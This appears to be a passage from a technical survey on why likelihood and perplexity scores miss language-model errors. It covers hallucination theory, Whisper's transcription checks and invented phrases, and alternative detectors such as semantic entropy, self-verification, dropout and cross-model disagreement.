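The second test used one false multiplication rule that added a number from a stored table. A longer table takes more information to describe. For the 86-million-parameter model, extending the table from 1 entry to 64 raised the share of comparisons favoring the correct solution over the single wrong solution in the data from 55.6% to 71.8%. Against every number the table could have supplied, the share fell slightly, from 55.6% to 51.3%. A model that hasn't learned the table spreads its probability over many entries, so comparing the correct solution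 with just one of them makes the model appear to prefer the truth.

He also used gzip to estimate how compressible the right and wrong solutions were. Across nine conditions, pairwise accuracy tended to be higher when the gap in compressibility was larger (rank correlation 0.67). But four of the nine came from the test with several rules, where adding rules made the text more varied and also inflated the accuracy. For the five conditions in that test, the gap's correlation with the corrected share was −0.90, although with so few points this could be chance. Neither experiment nor the gzip estimate showed that compression was the cause.

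Making errors predictable did lower the correct share. In larger models, Krestnikov compared random errors with errors that the model could predict from a visible digit in the problem, and measured both against the same set of possible wrong solutions. At 474 million parameters, the correct share was 54.9% for random errors and 43.4% for predictable ones. Against only the wrong solution that the digit selected, the correct solution still had 65.1%, so the lower share doesn't show that the model came to prefer the false answer. The models may simply have learned the arithmetic less well.

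One result is an exception to the pattern that models don't filter out consistent errors. With a single table entry, the second test also amounts to one consistent false rule, yet the correct solution held 55.6%. Krestnikov has no explanation for the difference, so the pattern describes most of his experiments but isn't a general rule.

### A limit set by memory

Another argument based on compression concerns facts with no pattern, such as phone numbers. Guo and Li prove in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (ICML 2026) that a model with too little memory to store such facts does best by giving some false claims the same confidence as true ones.

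The setting is idealised:

- There is a very large set of plausible claims, of which only a tiny, randomly chosen fraction are facts.
- Every other claim counts as false, so the model never has to guess about facts missing from its training data.
- The training data contains no mistakes.
- The model gives each claim a score between 0 and 1 as its estimate that the claim is a fact.
- The model can store only a limited number of bits about which claims are facts.

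Let μ_K be the distribution of scores over facts and μ_N the distribution over false claims. The theorem gives the memory needed per fact as the smallest possible value of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another:

bits per fact = minimum of Σ μ_K(x) × log₂(μ_K(x) / μ_N(x))

The minimum is over all pairs of distributions that keep the errors below a chosen level. If log loss measures the errors, there is only one best solution. Every fact gets the same score x. A fraction q of the false claims also get x, and all other false claims get 0. At the score x, μ_K is 1 and μ_N is q, so the sum reduces to:

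bits per fact = log₂(1 / q)

Suppose a system stores a 10-bit fingerprint for each fact and accepts any claim whose fingerprint matches. It will accept every fact, along with about one in 1,024 false claims. Each extra bit halves that rate, but no finite number of bits brings it to zero when the set of possible claims is unlimited.

Under the theorem, no threshold on x can remove the accepted false claims without rejecting every fact, but x is high only if facts carry enough weight in training. For a fixed q, minimising the log loss gives x = w / (w + q), where w is the weight on facts relative to false claims. With equal weights and 10 bits per fact, x is 0.999. If false claims carry 1,000 times the weight of facts, x is only 0.51.

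Log loss rules out forgetting, because giving a true fact a score of 0 incurs an infinite loss. Guo and Li also analyse systems that accept or reject each claim, and that may both accept false claims and reject true ones. By their formula, such a system with 10 bits per fact could cut its rate of false acceptances from one in 1,024 to about one in 4 million by forgetting half of the facts. But it would have to use its memory differently from the start. Applying a threshold afterwards to a model trained for log loss can't achieve this, since all the accepted claims share one score.

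Two experiments support the theorem. Guo and Li first trained tiny transformers to tell 15,145 random strings of letters from all others, and a visible group of false strings received the same high scores as the true ones. Putting more weight on the facts improved recall but made more false strings score high. The score distributions needed about 12% more information than the theoretical minimum. Guo and Li also fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model on 10,000 identification numbers, either random or from real books, and the results were within 14–22% of the minimum.

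A model can rate any number of claims at 0.999, but the probabilities of competing answers to one question can't add up to more than 1, so results about claim ratings don't automatically apply to likelihood scores. The analysis of accepting and rejecting claims does cover any rule that applies a threshold to a score, including token probabilities. It implies that, for facts without a pattern, a stricter threshold can reduce accepted errors only by rejecting more true answers, unless the model has more memory for those facts. Looking the facts up in an outside source avoids this limit.

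### Rewards for guessing

Kalai and colleagues start with facts that the model had little or no chance to learn. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday three times, instructing it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

Their account of pretraining links generating text to a simpler task, deciding whether a given statement is valid. They prove that the share of errors a base model generates is at least about twice its error rate on that task. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, this leads to a bound based on the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose fact appears only once:

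error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to a question, N is the number of training examples and δ measures miscalibration at one particular threshold. If 20% of birthdays appear once in the training data, the formula, ignoring δ, implies that a base model will get at least about 8% of birthdays wrong with a million examples and 18% with 100 million. The usual summary, that it will get at least 20% wrong, holds only for very large N.

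Such errors should be easy to spot in a calibrated base model. If the model has no information about a person's birthday, it spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, so any one date has a probability of about 0.003 and takes about 8.5 bits to encode. The low likelihood then correctly indicates that the date is a guess.

Grading changes this because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know", so a guess can raise the score but never lower it. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine use this kind of grading. Training a model for the best grade also pushes the probability of its most likely answer towards 1, whatever that answer's chance of being right, as with Wagner and Abend's biased coin.

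Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At t = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points, so answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 90%. They base their case for the role of grading on these incentives and the review of benchmarks, not on an experiment that changed the grading and counted confident errors.

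The two theories predict different likelihood scores for factual errors. If guessing is the main cause, wrong answers about rare facts should score low in base models and high only after post-training, and better grading should help. If limited memory is the main cause, some false claims should score as high as true ones even in a perfectly trained model that can abstain, and the remedy is more capacity or an outside source. The theories are compatible because Kalai and colleagues consider facts that the training data barely covers, while Guo and Li consider facts that it contains but the model can't fully store.

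The results for Mistral partly fit the first prediction, since its errors scored higher after instruction tuning. But Simhi and colleagues selected questions that the model could answer correctly six times in a row, so ignorance does not explain those errors well. The frequent associations that Hu and colleagues describe better explain answers such as Miley Cyrus and J.K. Rowling. Such wrong answers can score high before post-training.

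## Long and repetitive outputs

Length and repetition can keep a likelihood score from revealing an error, whatever the model learned about the subject. In a long output, averaging hides a single token to which the model assigned very low probability. In a repetitive output, each copy of a phrase makes the next copy easier to predict, so repetition improves the score even though it makes the text worse.

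### One improbable token among a thousand

Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens, of which 999 have a probability of 0.999 and one has a probability of 0.001. Its perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability, is:

perplexity = exp((999 × 0.0010 + 6.908) / 1,000) = exp(0.0079) = 1.008

Perplexity averages over tokens, so one improbable token has little effect on a long text. Suppose a 1,000-token text has 999 tokens with a probability of 0.999 and one with a probability of 0.001. The improbable token accounts for 10.0 of the text's 11.4 bits, but it raises the perplexity only from 1.001 to 1.008. The same token would raise the perplexity of a 100-token text to 1.07 and that of a 10-token text to 2.00, so a threshold of 1.1 would catch it only in the 10-token text. For the 1,000-token text to reach that threshold, the token would need a probability of about 10⁻⁴¹.

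Whether an error produces a low-probability token depends on where the text came from. In a reference text, such as the correct answer in a dataset, some tokens have tiny probabilities if the model predicts something else. When the model generates the text, the software picks each token from the model's own predictions. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so even a wrong token has the highest probability at its position. A score computed on the model's own output may therefore contain no sign of the error, even before averaging.

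### Why a model that copies one string must miscopy another

In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) study the perplexity of reference texts. They prove that if a model can copy one long string confidently, there is a nearly identical string that it copies wrongly, and that the mistake hardly affects perplexity.

In their task, the model receives a string of bits and a stop symbol, and has to write the same bits again. The proof makes four assumptions:

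- The model is a decoder-only Transformer, the design behind most language models, and its way of encoding positions meets a technical condition that most current methods satisfy.
- The software uses greedy decoding.
- There is an endless string α, and the model correctly copies every opening stretch of it, giving each correct bit a probability of at least 1 − γ, where γ is below one half.
- No probability falls below a fixed floor, which numerical safeguards in the software can guarantee.

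The key step is a continuity theorem that Pasten and colleagues proved in 2025. If two inputs have the same length, end in the same symbol, and differ in a small enough share of their positions, the model's next-token predictions for them are almost the same.

Flipping one of the first N bits of α gives a new N-bit string, β. The two strings differ in 1/N of their positions, which is as small as the theorem requires when N is large enough. The model's predictions for β are then close to its predictions for α at every step. Greedy decoding still produces α, so it gets the flipped bit wrong.

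To compute the perplexity for β, Veličković and colleagues look up the probability of each correct bit, with the bits the model has already written as context. At N − 1 positions, the correct bit is the same as in α and has nearly the same probability. At the flipped position, the correct bit may have a very low probability, but the floor limits how much it can add to the total, and dividing by N shrinks that amount towards zero. For large N, this gives:

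ln(perplexity of β) < −ln(1 − γ) + ε

Here ε can be arbitrarily small. If the model gives every correct bit of α a probability of at least 0.99, the perplexity of the correct copy of β eventually falls to about 1.01 or less, even though the model never writes it.

Scoring the model's own output gives a worse result. In response to β, the model writes α and assigns a probability of nearly 0.99 or more to every bit, including the wrong one. Taking the minimum token probability instead of the average wouldn't help, because no token in the output has a low probability.

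Random sampling may not avoid the problem. The chance of an error in copying N bits of α is at most N × γ, or 10% for 1,000 bits and γ = 0.0001. If the string is also long enough for the predictions on α and β to be very close, the model will usually write α when it should write β. The theory does not establish whether this happens for shorter strings.

The theorem doesn't establish how long the strings have to be or how often such pairs occur in practice, and no real model can copy an endless string. Veličković and colleagues therefore tested the prediction on a small Transformer trained to copy up to 16 bits and on Google's Gemma 3 4B. One string was all zeros, and the other was all zeros except for a 1 at the end.

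As the strings grew longer, each model's predictions for the two strings became more alike, and their perplexities converged. Even so, the probability of copying the all-zero string correctly stayed high at most lengths, while the probability of copying the other string correctly fell sharply. Gemma's results were noisier, partly because it sometimes predicted a line break or the end of its turn too early. Copying a long row of zeros also tests whether a model can count, so the lengths at which copying failed may not apply to ordinary text.

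### Higher confidence can outweigh accuracy

Averaging over fewer tokens would reduce the dilution, but Veličković and colleagues show that perplexity can mislead even when there is only one token to score. They consider a model that chooses between two labels, always with the same confidence c, and is right a share a of the time. The perplexity of the correct labels is then:

ln(perplexity) = −a ln c − (1 − a) ln(1 − c)

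This is the log loss in natural-log units. If confidence changes to c′, the accuracy a′ at which perplexity stays the same is:

a′ = (ln(old perplexity) + ln(1 − c′)) / (ln(1 − c′) − ln c′)

Suppose a model guesses at random, so a = 0.5, with a confidence of 0.6. Its log-perplexity is 0.714. If its confidence rises to 0.9, the formula gives:

a′ = (0.714 − 2.303) / (−2.303 + 0.105) = 0.723

The more confident model has to be right more than 72% of the time to have a lower perplexity than the model that guesses at random. At 70% accuracy its perplexity would be 2.15, compared with 2.04 for the random guesser, so someone choosing by perplexity would pick the guesser.

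Perplexity can also improve while accuracy falls. If a model with a confidence of 0.6 is right 90% of the time, raising its confidence to 0.9 improves perplexity as long as accuracy stays above about 80%. Someone who tracks only perplexity would therefore miss a drop in accuracy of nearly ten points and conclude that the model had improved.

Log loss is still a sound measure of probabilities, because a model that is right 70% of the time at a confidence of 0.9 is overconfident, but it should not be read as a measure of accuracy. Perplexity on the model's own choices would be even less informative here. It equals 1/c, where c is the model's confidence, whatever the accuracy. If confidence rose from 0.6 to 0.9, perplexity would fall from 1.67 to 1.11 even if the model got no better at the task.

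To see how often this matters in practice, Veličković and colleagues trained a Transformer on parity, the task of telling whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones. They trained it for 5,000 steps on strings of up to 16 bits, saved a copy every 100 steps, and compared each copy's perplexity with its accuracy, measured as an F1 score.

On new strings of the same lengths as in training, the correlation was −0.94, so copies with lower perplexity were nearly always more accurate. On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive. The most accurate copy on those strings had one of the worst perplexities. It was also among the most confident, so each error raised its perplexity a lot. This is one small model on one artificial task, but it shows that a relationship between perplexity and accuracy can reverse when inputs are longer than those used to establish it.

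### Why repetition scores well

A model stuck in a loop writes the same word or phrase over and over. Language models learn to continue patterns in the preceding text, so after several identical sentences, they predict another copy with high probability. Each repeat strengthens the pattern and makes the loop harder to leave.

Suppose a ten-token phrase has a probability of 0.30 per token the first time, 0.90 the second time and 0.99 in every later copy. A single copy has an average log-probability of −1.20, which is a length-normalised likelihood of 0.30. With 20 copies, the average log-probability is −0.07 and the likelihood is 0.93. Only the first copy carries any information, and the repeats dilute its effect on the average.

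OpenAI's developers saw more loops in their speech recognition model, Whisper, under greedy decoding, as one would expect if loops consist of likely tokens. He et al. also found that rewarding a language model for a high average log-probability made it repeat itself.

Detecting a loop therefore requires a check that doesn't use the model's probabilities, such as the gzip compression ratio. Gzip shrinks "Thank you for watching" repeated 20 times to about a tenth of its size, but it shrinks ordinary prose of the same length far less.

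### The checks in Whisper

Whisper uses both kinds of check. It processes audio in windows of 30 seconds. One part of the model, the encoder, turns the sound into numbers, and the other, the decoder, is a language model that writes the transcript from them. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), the paper that introduced Whisper, describes these rules:

| Condition | What the software does |
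|---|---|
| Average log-probability below −1 | Transcribes the segment again at a higher temperature |
| Gzip ratio above 2.4 | Transcribes the segment again at a higher temperature |
| No-speech probability above 0.6 and average log-probability below −1 | Treats the segment as silence |

The first attempt uses a temperature of 0 and a search that keeps five candidate transcripts. Each retry adds 0.2 to the temperature, up to 1.0. The no-speech probability is the probability the model gives to a special token that marks a segment without speech.

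An average log-probability of −1 is a length-normalised likelihood of 0.37, or a perplexity of 2.72, so the first rule catches only transcripts that are improbable throughout. In the invented loop above, a single copy of the phrase would fail this rule at −1.20, but 20 copies would pass at −0.07. The gzip rule would catch the loop, but it could also reject a correct transcript of someone chanting, counting or repeating themselves.

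In OpenAI's own test, the retry rule did not change the measured word error rate (roughly, the share of words transcribed wrongly) on any of seven sets of long recordings. The rule was added after a five-candidate search, which had already lowered the average rate from 11.0% to 10.6% and may have prevented most loops. Adding the silence rule then lowered the average to 10.2%.

An average over whole recordings can also hide rare but serious failures. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) examined a version of Whisper that another group had adapted for Malay. The model's word error rate on real Malaysian speech was 60.7%, but it fell to 33.9% after Zolkepli removed the roughly 1% of clips with a token repeated six or more times in a row.

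Zolkepli also made 1,440 clips in which a word or phrase occurs a known number of times, and compared that number with the count in each transcript. At the 95th percentile, large-v3, one of OpenAI's largest versions of Whisper, wrote the correct number, while a smaller version called turbo wrote 18.3 times the correct number. These tests ran without retries, so they measure how often the models loop rather than how well the thresholds detect loops.

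Some systems that run Whisper lack this protection. Zolkepli notes that vLLM, a popular program for running models, has no setting for either the log-probability threshold or the gzip threshold. OpenAI's hosted service still raises the temperature automatically based on log-probability, according to *Create transcription*, a page in its current documentation.

### Short inventions that pass both checks

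Whisper sometimes writes fluent sentences that nobody spoke. "Thank you for watching" is a common one, probably because such phrases appear in video subtitles over music or silence. The phrase is too short and varied for the gzip rule to catch, and the model also assigns it a high probability.

Suppose the phrase and its full stop make five tokens, the first with a probability of 0.30 and the others with 0.95 each. The average log-probability is −0.28, far above the threshold of −1. Once the phrase has begun, the remaining tokens are easy to predict, so they raise the average even though the first token was uncertain. The average would fall below the threshold only if the first token's probability were below 0.01. For comparison, an ordinary sentence about a beach in OpenAI's documentation has an average log-probability of −0.29 and a gzip ratio of 1.24.

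The silence rule has the same weakness because it removes a phrase only when the no-speech probability is high and the average log-probability is low. If the no-speech probability is 0.95 but an invented phrase has an average log-probability of −0.28, the phrase stays in the transcript.

*Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports how often the rule fails on 26,963 recordings of non-speech audio, including street sounds and background noise. With the default thresholds, 86.9% of the clips passed as speech for large-v3 and 72.6% for a small version. Some clips may have contained voices, but removing those labelled as speech, music or human sounds from one source collection lowered its rate for large-v3 only slightly, from 75.0% to 73.6%.

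These figures count all clips that the rule failed to classify as silent, whatever the transcript contained. They don't separate clips with a low no-speech probability from clips with a high average log-probability. Aparin and colleagues observe that invented text often has both.

Zolkepli counted transcripts with actual words in them. Without retries or a silence rule, large-v3 wrote something for all 42 clips of room noise, but in 16 of them it wrote no words, only marks such as a full stop. The table shows how often it wrote words:

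| Audio without speech | Clips | Transcripts with words |
|---|---|---|
| Room noise | 42 | 61.9% |
| Music | 600 | 97.0% |
| Other sounds | 1,168 | 89.9% |
| Real recordings that a speech detector marked as voice-free | 4,421 | 99.9% |

Many recordings in the last group were included because a Whisper model had produced words for them, so the group is not a random sample. About 54% of its transcripts exactly matched an entry on a list of phrases Whisper is known to make up, so many of these errors are stock phrases. Filtering out the listed phrases can catch them, but it can also delete real speech when someone does say "thank you for watching".

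Invented text is much rarer in transcripts of people talking. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) used OpenAI's service in 2023, with its default settings, to transcribe 13,140 short recordings of interviews. They found invented phrases or sentences in 1.4% of the transcripts. The rate was 1.7% for speakers with aphasia, a language disorder that often causes long pauses, and 1.2% for the others. Transcripts were more likely to contain invented text when a larger share of the recording was silent.

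To find these errors, Koenecke and colleagues transcribed the recordings twice and checked by hand the passages that differed. This misses inventions that came out the same both times, so the true rate was probably higher. The differences are surprising at a temperature of 0, where sampling should play no part. Retries could explain some of them, because a retry samples at a higher temperature and can replace one bad transcript with another that happens to pass. The service had improved by December 2023, when 12 of the 187 recordings with confirmed inventions still had them.

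### Log-probability as a detector in speech recognition

Whisper's thresholds could fail simply because OpenAI set them badly. Jasiński, Barański and colleagues (2026) tested whether better use of the same numbers would help in *From Text Metrics to Model Internals*. They used recordings of companies' earnings calls. Human annotators had marked invented text in 858 of 3,611 large-v3 transcripts, and only 18 others contained loops.

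A classifier trained on the average log-probability, the gzip ratio and the no-speech probability had an F1 of 23.6%. F1 combines the share of flagged transcripts that contain inventions with the share of inventions flagged. Flagging every transcript would score higher, with an F1 of 38% if 24% of transcripts contain inventions, as in the full dataset, or 26% if only 15% do.

F1 also depends on the classifier's threshold, so a low F1 doesn't prove that the three numbers contain no information. The test may also have been unusually hard, because if the transcripts came from Whisper's standard procedure, retries had already replaced some of the low-scoring ones. But a classifier using the model's internal activations reached an F1 of 62.1% on the same data, so the information needed to find many of the errors was available elsewhere in the model.

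Jasiński and colleagues also tested measures that need only the transcript and the length of the audio. The number of characters per second had an AUROC of 0.682, and the transcript's perplexity under GPT-2, an older text-only model, scored 0.660. A measure of repeated five-word sequences scored 0.503, no better than chance, because few of the errors were loops. The inventions that all of their main detectors missed were almost always single short words such as "was", which have little effect on any average over the transcript.

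Likelihood did better in two newer speech models. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (Waldendorf, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Tsymbalov, 2026) tested perplexity and mean token entropy as baselines for Qwen-2-Audio and Voxtral-3B, which combine a language model with an audio encoder. The paper reports the area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC), which is roughly the average share of flagged outputs that are invented as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. For a random score, PR-AUC equals the share of invented outputs in the data. The table gives the range over both models.

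| Task | Share of inventions | Perplexity | Mean entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribing parliamentary speeches | about 3% | 0.41–0.49 | 0.44–0.49 |
| Transcribing phone calls | 16–21% | 0.56–0.69 | 0.59–0.67 |
| Translating speech | 5% | 0.15–0.23 | 0.17–0.25 |

All the scores are far above chance, but they leave many errors undetected. On the parliamentary speeches, a perplexity threshold for Qwen-2-Audio caught 49% of the inventions, and 51% of the transcripts it flagged were inventions. A threshold for Voxtral-3B caught 39%, and 42% of the transcripts it flagged were inventions.

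Waldendorf and colleagues conclude that uncertainty is more useful on noisy phone calls, where the models are less confident overall. Part of the higher PR-AUC on the calls comes from their larger share of inventions, which raises the PR-AUC of any score, even a random one. Compared with chance, perplexity did better on the speeches than on the calls.

The labels make the task easier than it would be in practice. Waldendorf and colleagues labelled a transcript as invented if its wording and meaning differed enough from the reference. They also checked 1,950 transcripts by hand. Of those labelled as invented, 98% really were, but the labels covered only 44% of all the invented transcripts. The test therefore focuses on severe cases and counts many milder ones as correct.

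### Looking for a local drop

Averaging can hide a low-probability token, but comparing each token with its neighbours may reveal it. OpenAI's newer transcription models can return a log-probability for each token. In OpenAI's example of a 16-token sentence, the first word, "Hey", has a probability of 0.35 and the last, "ideally", has 0.56. Nearly all the other tokens are close to 1, so the sentence's length-normalised likelihood is 0.90. Comparing neighbouring tokens would draw attention to those two words, whether or not they are wrong.

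Corpataux, Scius-Bertrand and Wolf (2026), in *Detecting Whisper Hallucinations with Local Confidence Contrasts*, turned this into a measure of sudden falls in confidence between neighbouring tokens. They combined the measure with other features in a classifier, which they tested on FLEURS, a collection of sentences read aloud in many languages. The classifier consistently beat the baseline, and its average precision, a measure much like PR-AUC, was 0.64. This figure can't be compared with those of Waldendorf and colleagues because average precision depends on how common errors are.

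Local drops should help most when invented text interrupts an otherwise clear transcript. They should help less when the whole segment is a stock phrase, because there may be no drop after the first word. Confidence also can't show whether the words depended on the audio. *Residual Stream Contrast* (2026) tests that dependence by re-scoring each transcript with the audio removed, and reports an AUROC 0.051 higher than that of average log-probability on 1,663 examples.

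### Machine translation

Likelihood has a better record in text translation, where some errors are invented text with no connection to the source. Waldendorf and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Guerreiro, Voita and Martins, which found that a translation's average log-probability per token detects such errors effectively. They also describe uncertainty scores as strong baselines in text translation generally, which makes the weak results in their own test on speech translation more notable.

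The two tasks may differ in what counts as an error. For speech translation, Waldendorf and colleagues scored translations automatically and labelled the lowest 5% as inventions. Some of these may be ordinary mistranslations that stay close to the source but get a name or a verb wrong. A translation that ignores its source is more likely to have a low probability overall, while a single wrong word can have little effect on the average.

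Detecting invented content is also different from ranking ordinary translations by quality. For ranking, Flores and colleagues found that average token probability was almost unrelated to quality for one small model and moderately related for another. A good translation can score lower because the model divides probability among several possible wordings.

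## Adding a second signal

A confidently wrong answer has a high likelihood score, so catching it takes information that the score doesn't contain. A second check is useful only if it catches these high-scoring errors. It can have a high AUROC over all answers and still add nothing if it only finds errors that a likelihood threshold would already have withheld.

Sampling the same model again adds the least new information. Querying a different model adds more, and checking the answer against the source it should be based on adds the most.

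### Sampling again and grouping by meaning

Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues proposed in 2023, measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning when it answers the same question several times. The software samples perhaps ten answers and puts two of them in the same group if each implies the other. The score is the entropy over the groups:

semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c)

Here p(c) is the probability of group c, and the simplest estimate is its share of the samples. Suppose we ask a model for Australia's capital ten times, and it answers "Canberra" five times, "It's Canberra" three times and "Sydney" twice. The entropy over strings is 1.49 bits, but the entropy over meanings is only 0.72 bits, because eight of the ten answers mean the same thing. If all ten answers were "Sydney", the semantic entropy would be 0, the same as for ten correct answers.

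Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested how well several detectors find such repeated errors. They counted an error as repeated if the model's greedy answer and 15 samples all had the same wrong meaning. The table shows the range of AUROC over four models and two datasets, one of trivia questions and one of science questions:

| Detector | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
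|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| The model's own true-or-false verdict | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Classifier trained on internal activations | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

The poor result for semantic entropy follows from how the researchers selected the errors. When every sample agrees, the entropy is about 0, so no correct answer can score lower. The other detectors also did worse on repeated errors, though the selection didn't put them at this disadvantage.

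Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples than smaller models did, but about as many errors that repeated across samples. Resampling may therefore miss a growing share of the remaining errors as models improve.

That share can be large on hard questions. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that participants in a graduate course had sampled from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, with 50 samples per question in each run. On the four-option science questions of GPQA Diamond, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. In a smaller test of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, with ten samples for each of 48 questions, at least 80% of samples agreed on 88% of questions, and the majority answer was wrong on 36% of those questions. Some of the reference answers may be wrong, which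 would inflate these error rates.

Part of the agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled them, GPT-4.1's majority answer kept the same content on only 56% of 48 questions. Shuffling options takes no more compute than plain resampling and can expose errors that depend on the prompt. Rewording the prompt's introduction might also expose the high-certainty errors that Simhi and colleagues studied, since many did not recur under a different introduction.

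The main drawback of semantic entropy is that the model has to generate extra answers. Stopping once the samples agree reduces the number needed. In a simulation by Ding, stopping early took an average of 19.8 samples instead of 50, with the same error rate for the majority answer.

### Asking the model to judge its answer

In self-verification, the software shows the model its finished answer and asks whether it is true or false. The score is the probability of "True" as a share of the two options:

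p(True) = P("True") / (P("True") + P("False"))

Ma and colleagues tested self-verification on the school mathematics problems they had used to compare token scores. It had a lower ECE than the arithmetic mean over answer tokens in 12 of 15 pairings of model and dataset, but a lower ECE than the better of the two full-output scores in only 2.

The verdict's probability can saturate near 1, just as answer-token probabilities can. DeepSeek-R1-8B answered 32.0% of the GSMHard problems correctly, but its ECE of 0.634 implies an average p(True) of about 0.95.

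Standard self-verification sends the question and the complete answer through the model again, which takes a lot of computation when the reasoning is long. Ma and colleagues also tried appending the true-or-false question to the original output. If the software keeps the model's state after the answer, it can reuse the earlier computation and process only the added text. This reduced the number of extra tokens to process by 88% on average, with a similar ECE.

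In self-verification, the model judges its own answer with the same knowledge it had when it made the mistake. Stated confidence has a related weakness, as it barely separated correct answers from plausible wrong ones in Kim and Kang's test. Self-verification can still help detect repeated errors. Its AUROC was as high as 0.75 in tests by Tan and colleagues, but only 0.53 for one model and dataset.

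### Switching off parts of the network

Dropout disables a random part of a neural network. It is normally a training technique, but it can also test how stable a finished answer is. Ma and colleagues kept the model's reasoning and answer fixed, ran the text through the model several times with different parts disabled, and compared the predictions at each answer token:

disagreement = H(average prediction) − average H(single prediction)

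H is entropy. Suppose one pass gives "12" a probability of 0.99 and "14" a probability of 0.01, and another pass gives the reverse. Each prediction has an entropy of 0.08 bits, so either pass alone would look confident. The average of the two predictions is an even split with an entropy of 1 bit, so the disagreement is 0.92 bits. To get a confidence score, the researchers convert each token's disagreement to a value between 0 and 1 and take the average.

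The table compares ECE on GSMHard:

| Model | Answer tokens, arithmetic | Full output, geometric | Self-verification | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.622 | 0.320 | 0.333 | 0.152 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.725 | 0.597 | 0.251 | 0.078 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 0.637 | 0.556 | 0.634 | 0.102 |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking | 0.190 | 0.128 | 0.183 | 0.028 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 0.298 | 0.256 | 0.285 | 0.188 |

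Dropout had the lowest ECE for every model on GSMHard. Across all 15 model-dataset pairs, it was lowest in 6, while a full-output score was lowest in 8 and self-verification in 1. As with the geometric mean, part of dropout's advantage on GSMHard may come from giving lower scores, so the results don't show that it is better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Ma and colleagues also tuned the dropout rate separately for each model and dataset, whereas the token scores were not tuned this way.

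The measurement became stable after about five passes, which take roughly five times the compute of a single pass. It also requires access to the model's internals. Because the reasoning stays fixed, every pass may copy the same wrong total from it.

### Comparing answers from different models

A second model can reveal an error that the first one repeats every time. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, measure how similar a model's answers are to each other and to the answers of a group of models:

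- Self-disagreement (the paper's "aleatoric uncertainty") = 1 − average similarity among the model's own answers
- Total uncertainty = 1 − average similarity between the model's answers and the group's answers
- Cross-model disagreement ("epistemic uncertainty") = total uncertainty − self-disagreement

Suppose a model always gives the same answer, and its average similarity to the group's answers is 0.3. Self-disagreement is 0, so resampling shows no problem, but total uncertainty is 0.7. If the model's answers instead had an average similarity of 0.6 to each other and 0.5 to the group's answers, total uncertainty would be 0.5, with 0.4 from the model's own variation and only 0.1 from the difference between models.

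Hamidieh and colleagues tested five open models from different companies, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on ten tasks with 100 prompts each. To keep the number of samples equal, they took two answers from each of the five models for total uncertainty and ten from one model for self-disagreement. The AUROC over all models and tasks was 0.746 for total uncertainty and 0.707 for self-disagreement. Among the 5% of answers with the lowest self-disagreement, where a second signal is most needed to find errors, wrong answers had significantly higher cross-model disagreement than right ones.

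For a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the average AUROC over eight of the tasks was:

| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Total uncertainty | 0.718 |
| Self-disagreement | 0.617 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.584 |
| Perplexity | 0.562 |
| Self-verification | 0.486 |

The best of the other methods tested reached 0.639. On a set of short factual questions, total uncertainty also raised the AUROC for GPT-4o from 0.59 to 0.70 and for Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 0.53 to 0.58.

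Lead author Kimia Hamidieh says in MIT News' *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models* that the team tried more complex ways to choose the group of models, but taking models from different companies worked best.

The method can penalise a model for being better than its peers. Llama-3.1-8B was the most accurate of the five on GSM8K, but its AUROC there fell from 0.727 with self-disagreement to 0.626 with total uncertainty. Disagreement is also a weaker indicator of correctness when a question has many good answers. For example, two models can write different but equally valid summaries of a news article.

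### Counting the tokens where two models diverge

Another model can also help without writing its own answer. In *Probability is Not Enough*, Li and colleagues run a smaller model over the finished output and count the tokens at which the two models' predictions differ sharply. In a pilot study, they had replaced token probabilities with a constant, and the results suggested that a count alone could improve calibration, so they looked for a more informative set of tokens to count.

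They measure the difference with Jensen–Shannon divergence, the dropout formula above applied to two models' predictions. In bits, it runs from 0 for identical predictions to 1 for predictions with no overlap. If one model gives two candidates probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 and the other gives the reverse, the divergence is 0.71. With probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20 instead, it is 0.28. The threshold was 0.50 for Qwen2.5 models, so only the first case would exceed it.

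If m tokens exceed the threshold, the confidence is:

confidence = 0.95 − 0.09m, but never less than 0.05

An output with no divergent tokens gets 0.95, one with five gets 0.50, and one with ten or more gets 0.05. A second version raises the mean token probability of the full output to the power m + 4.

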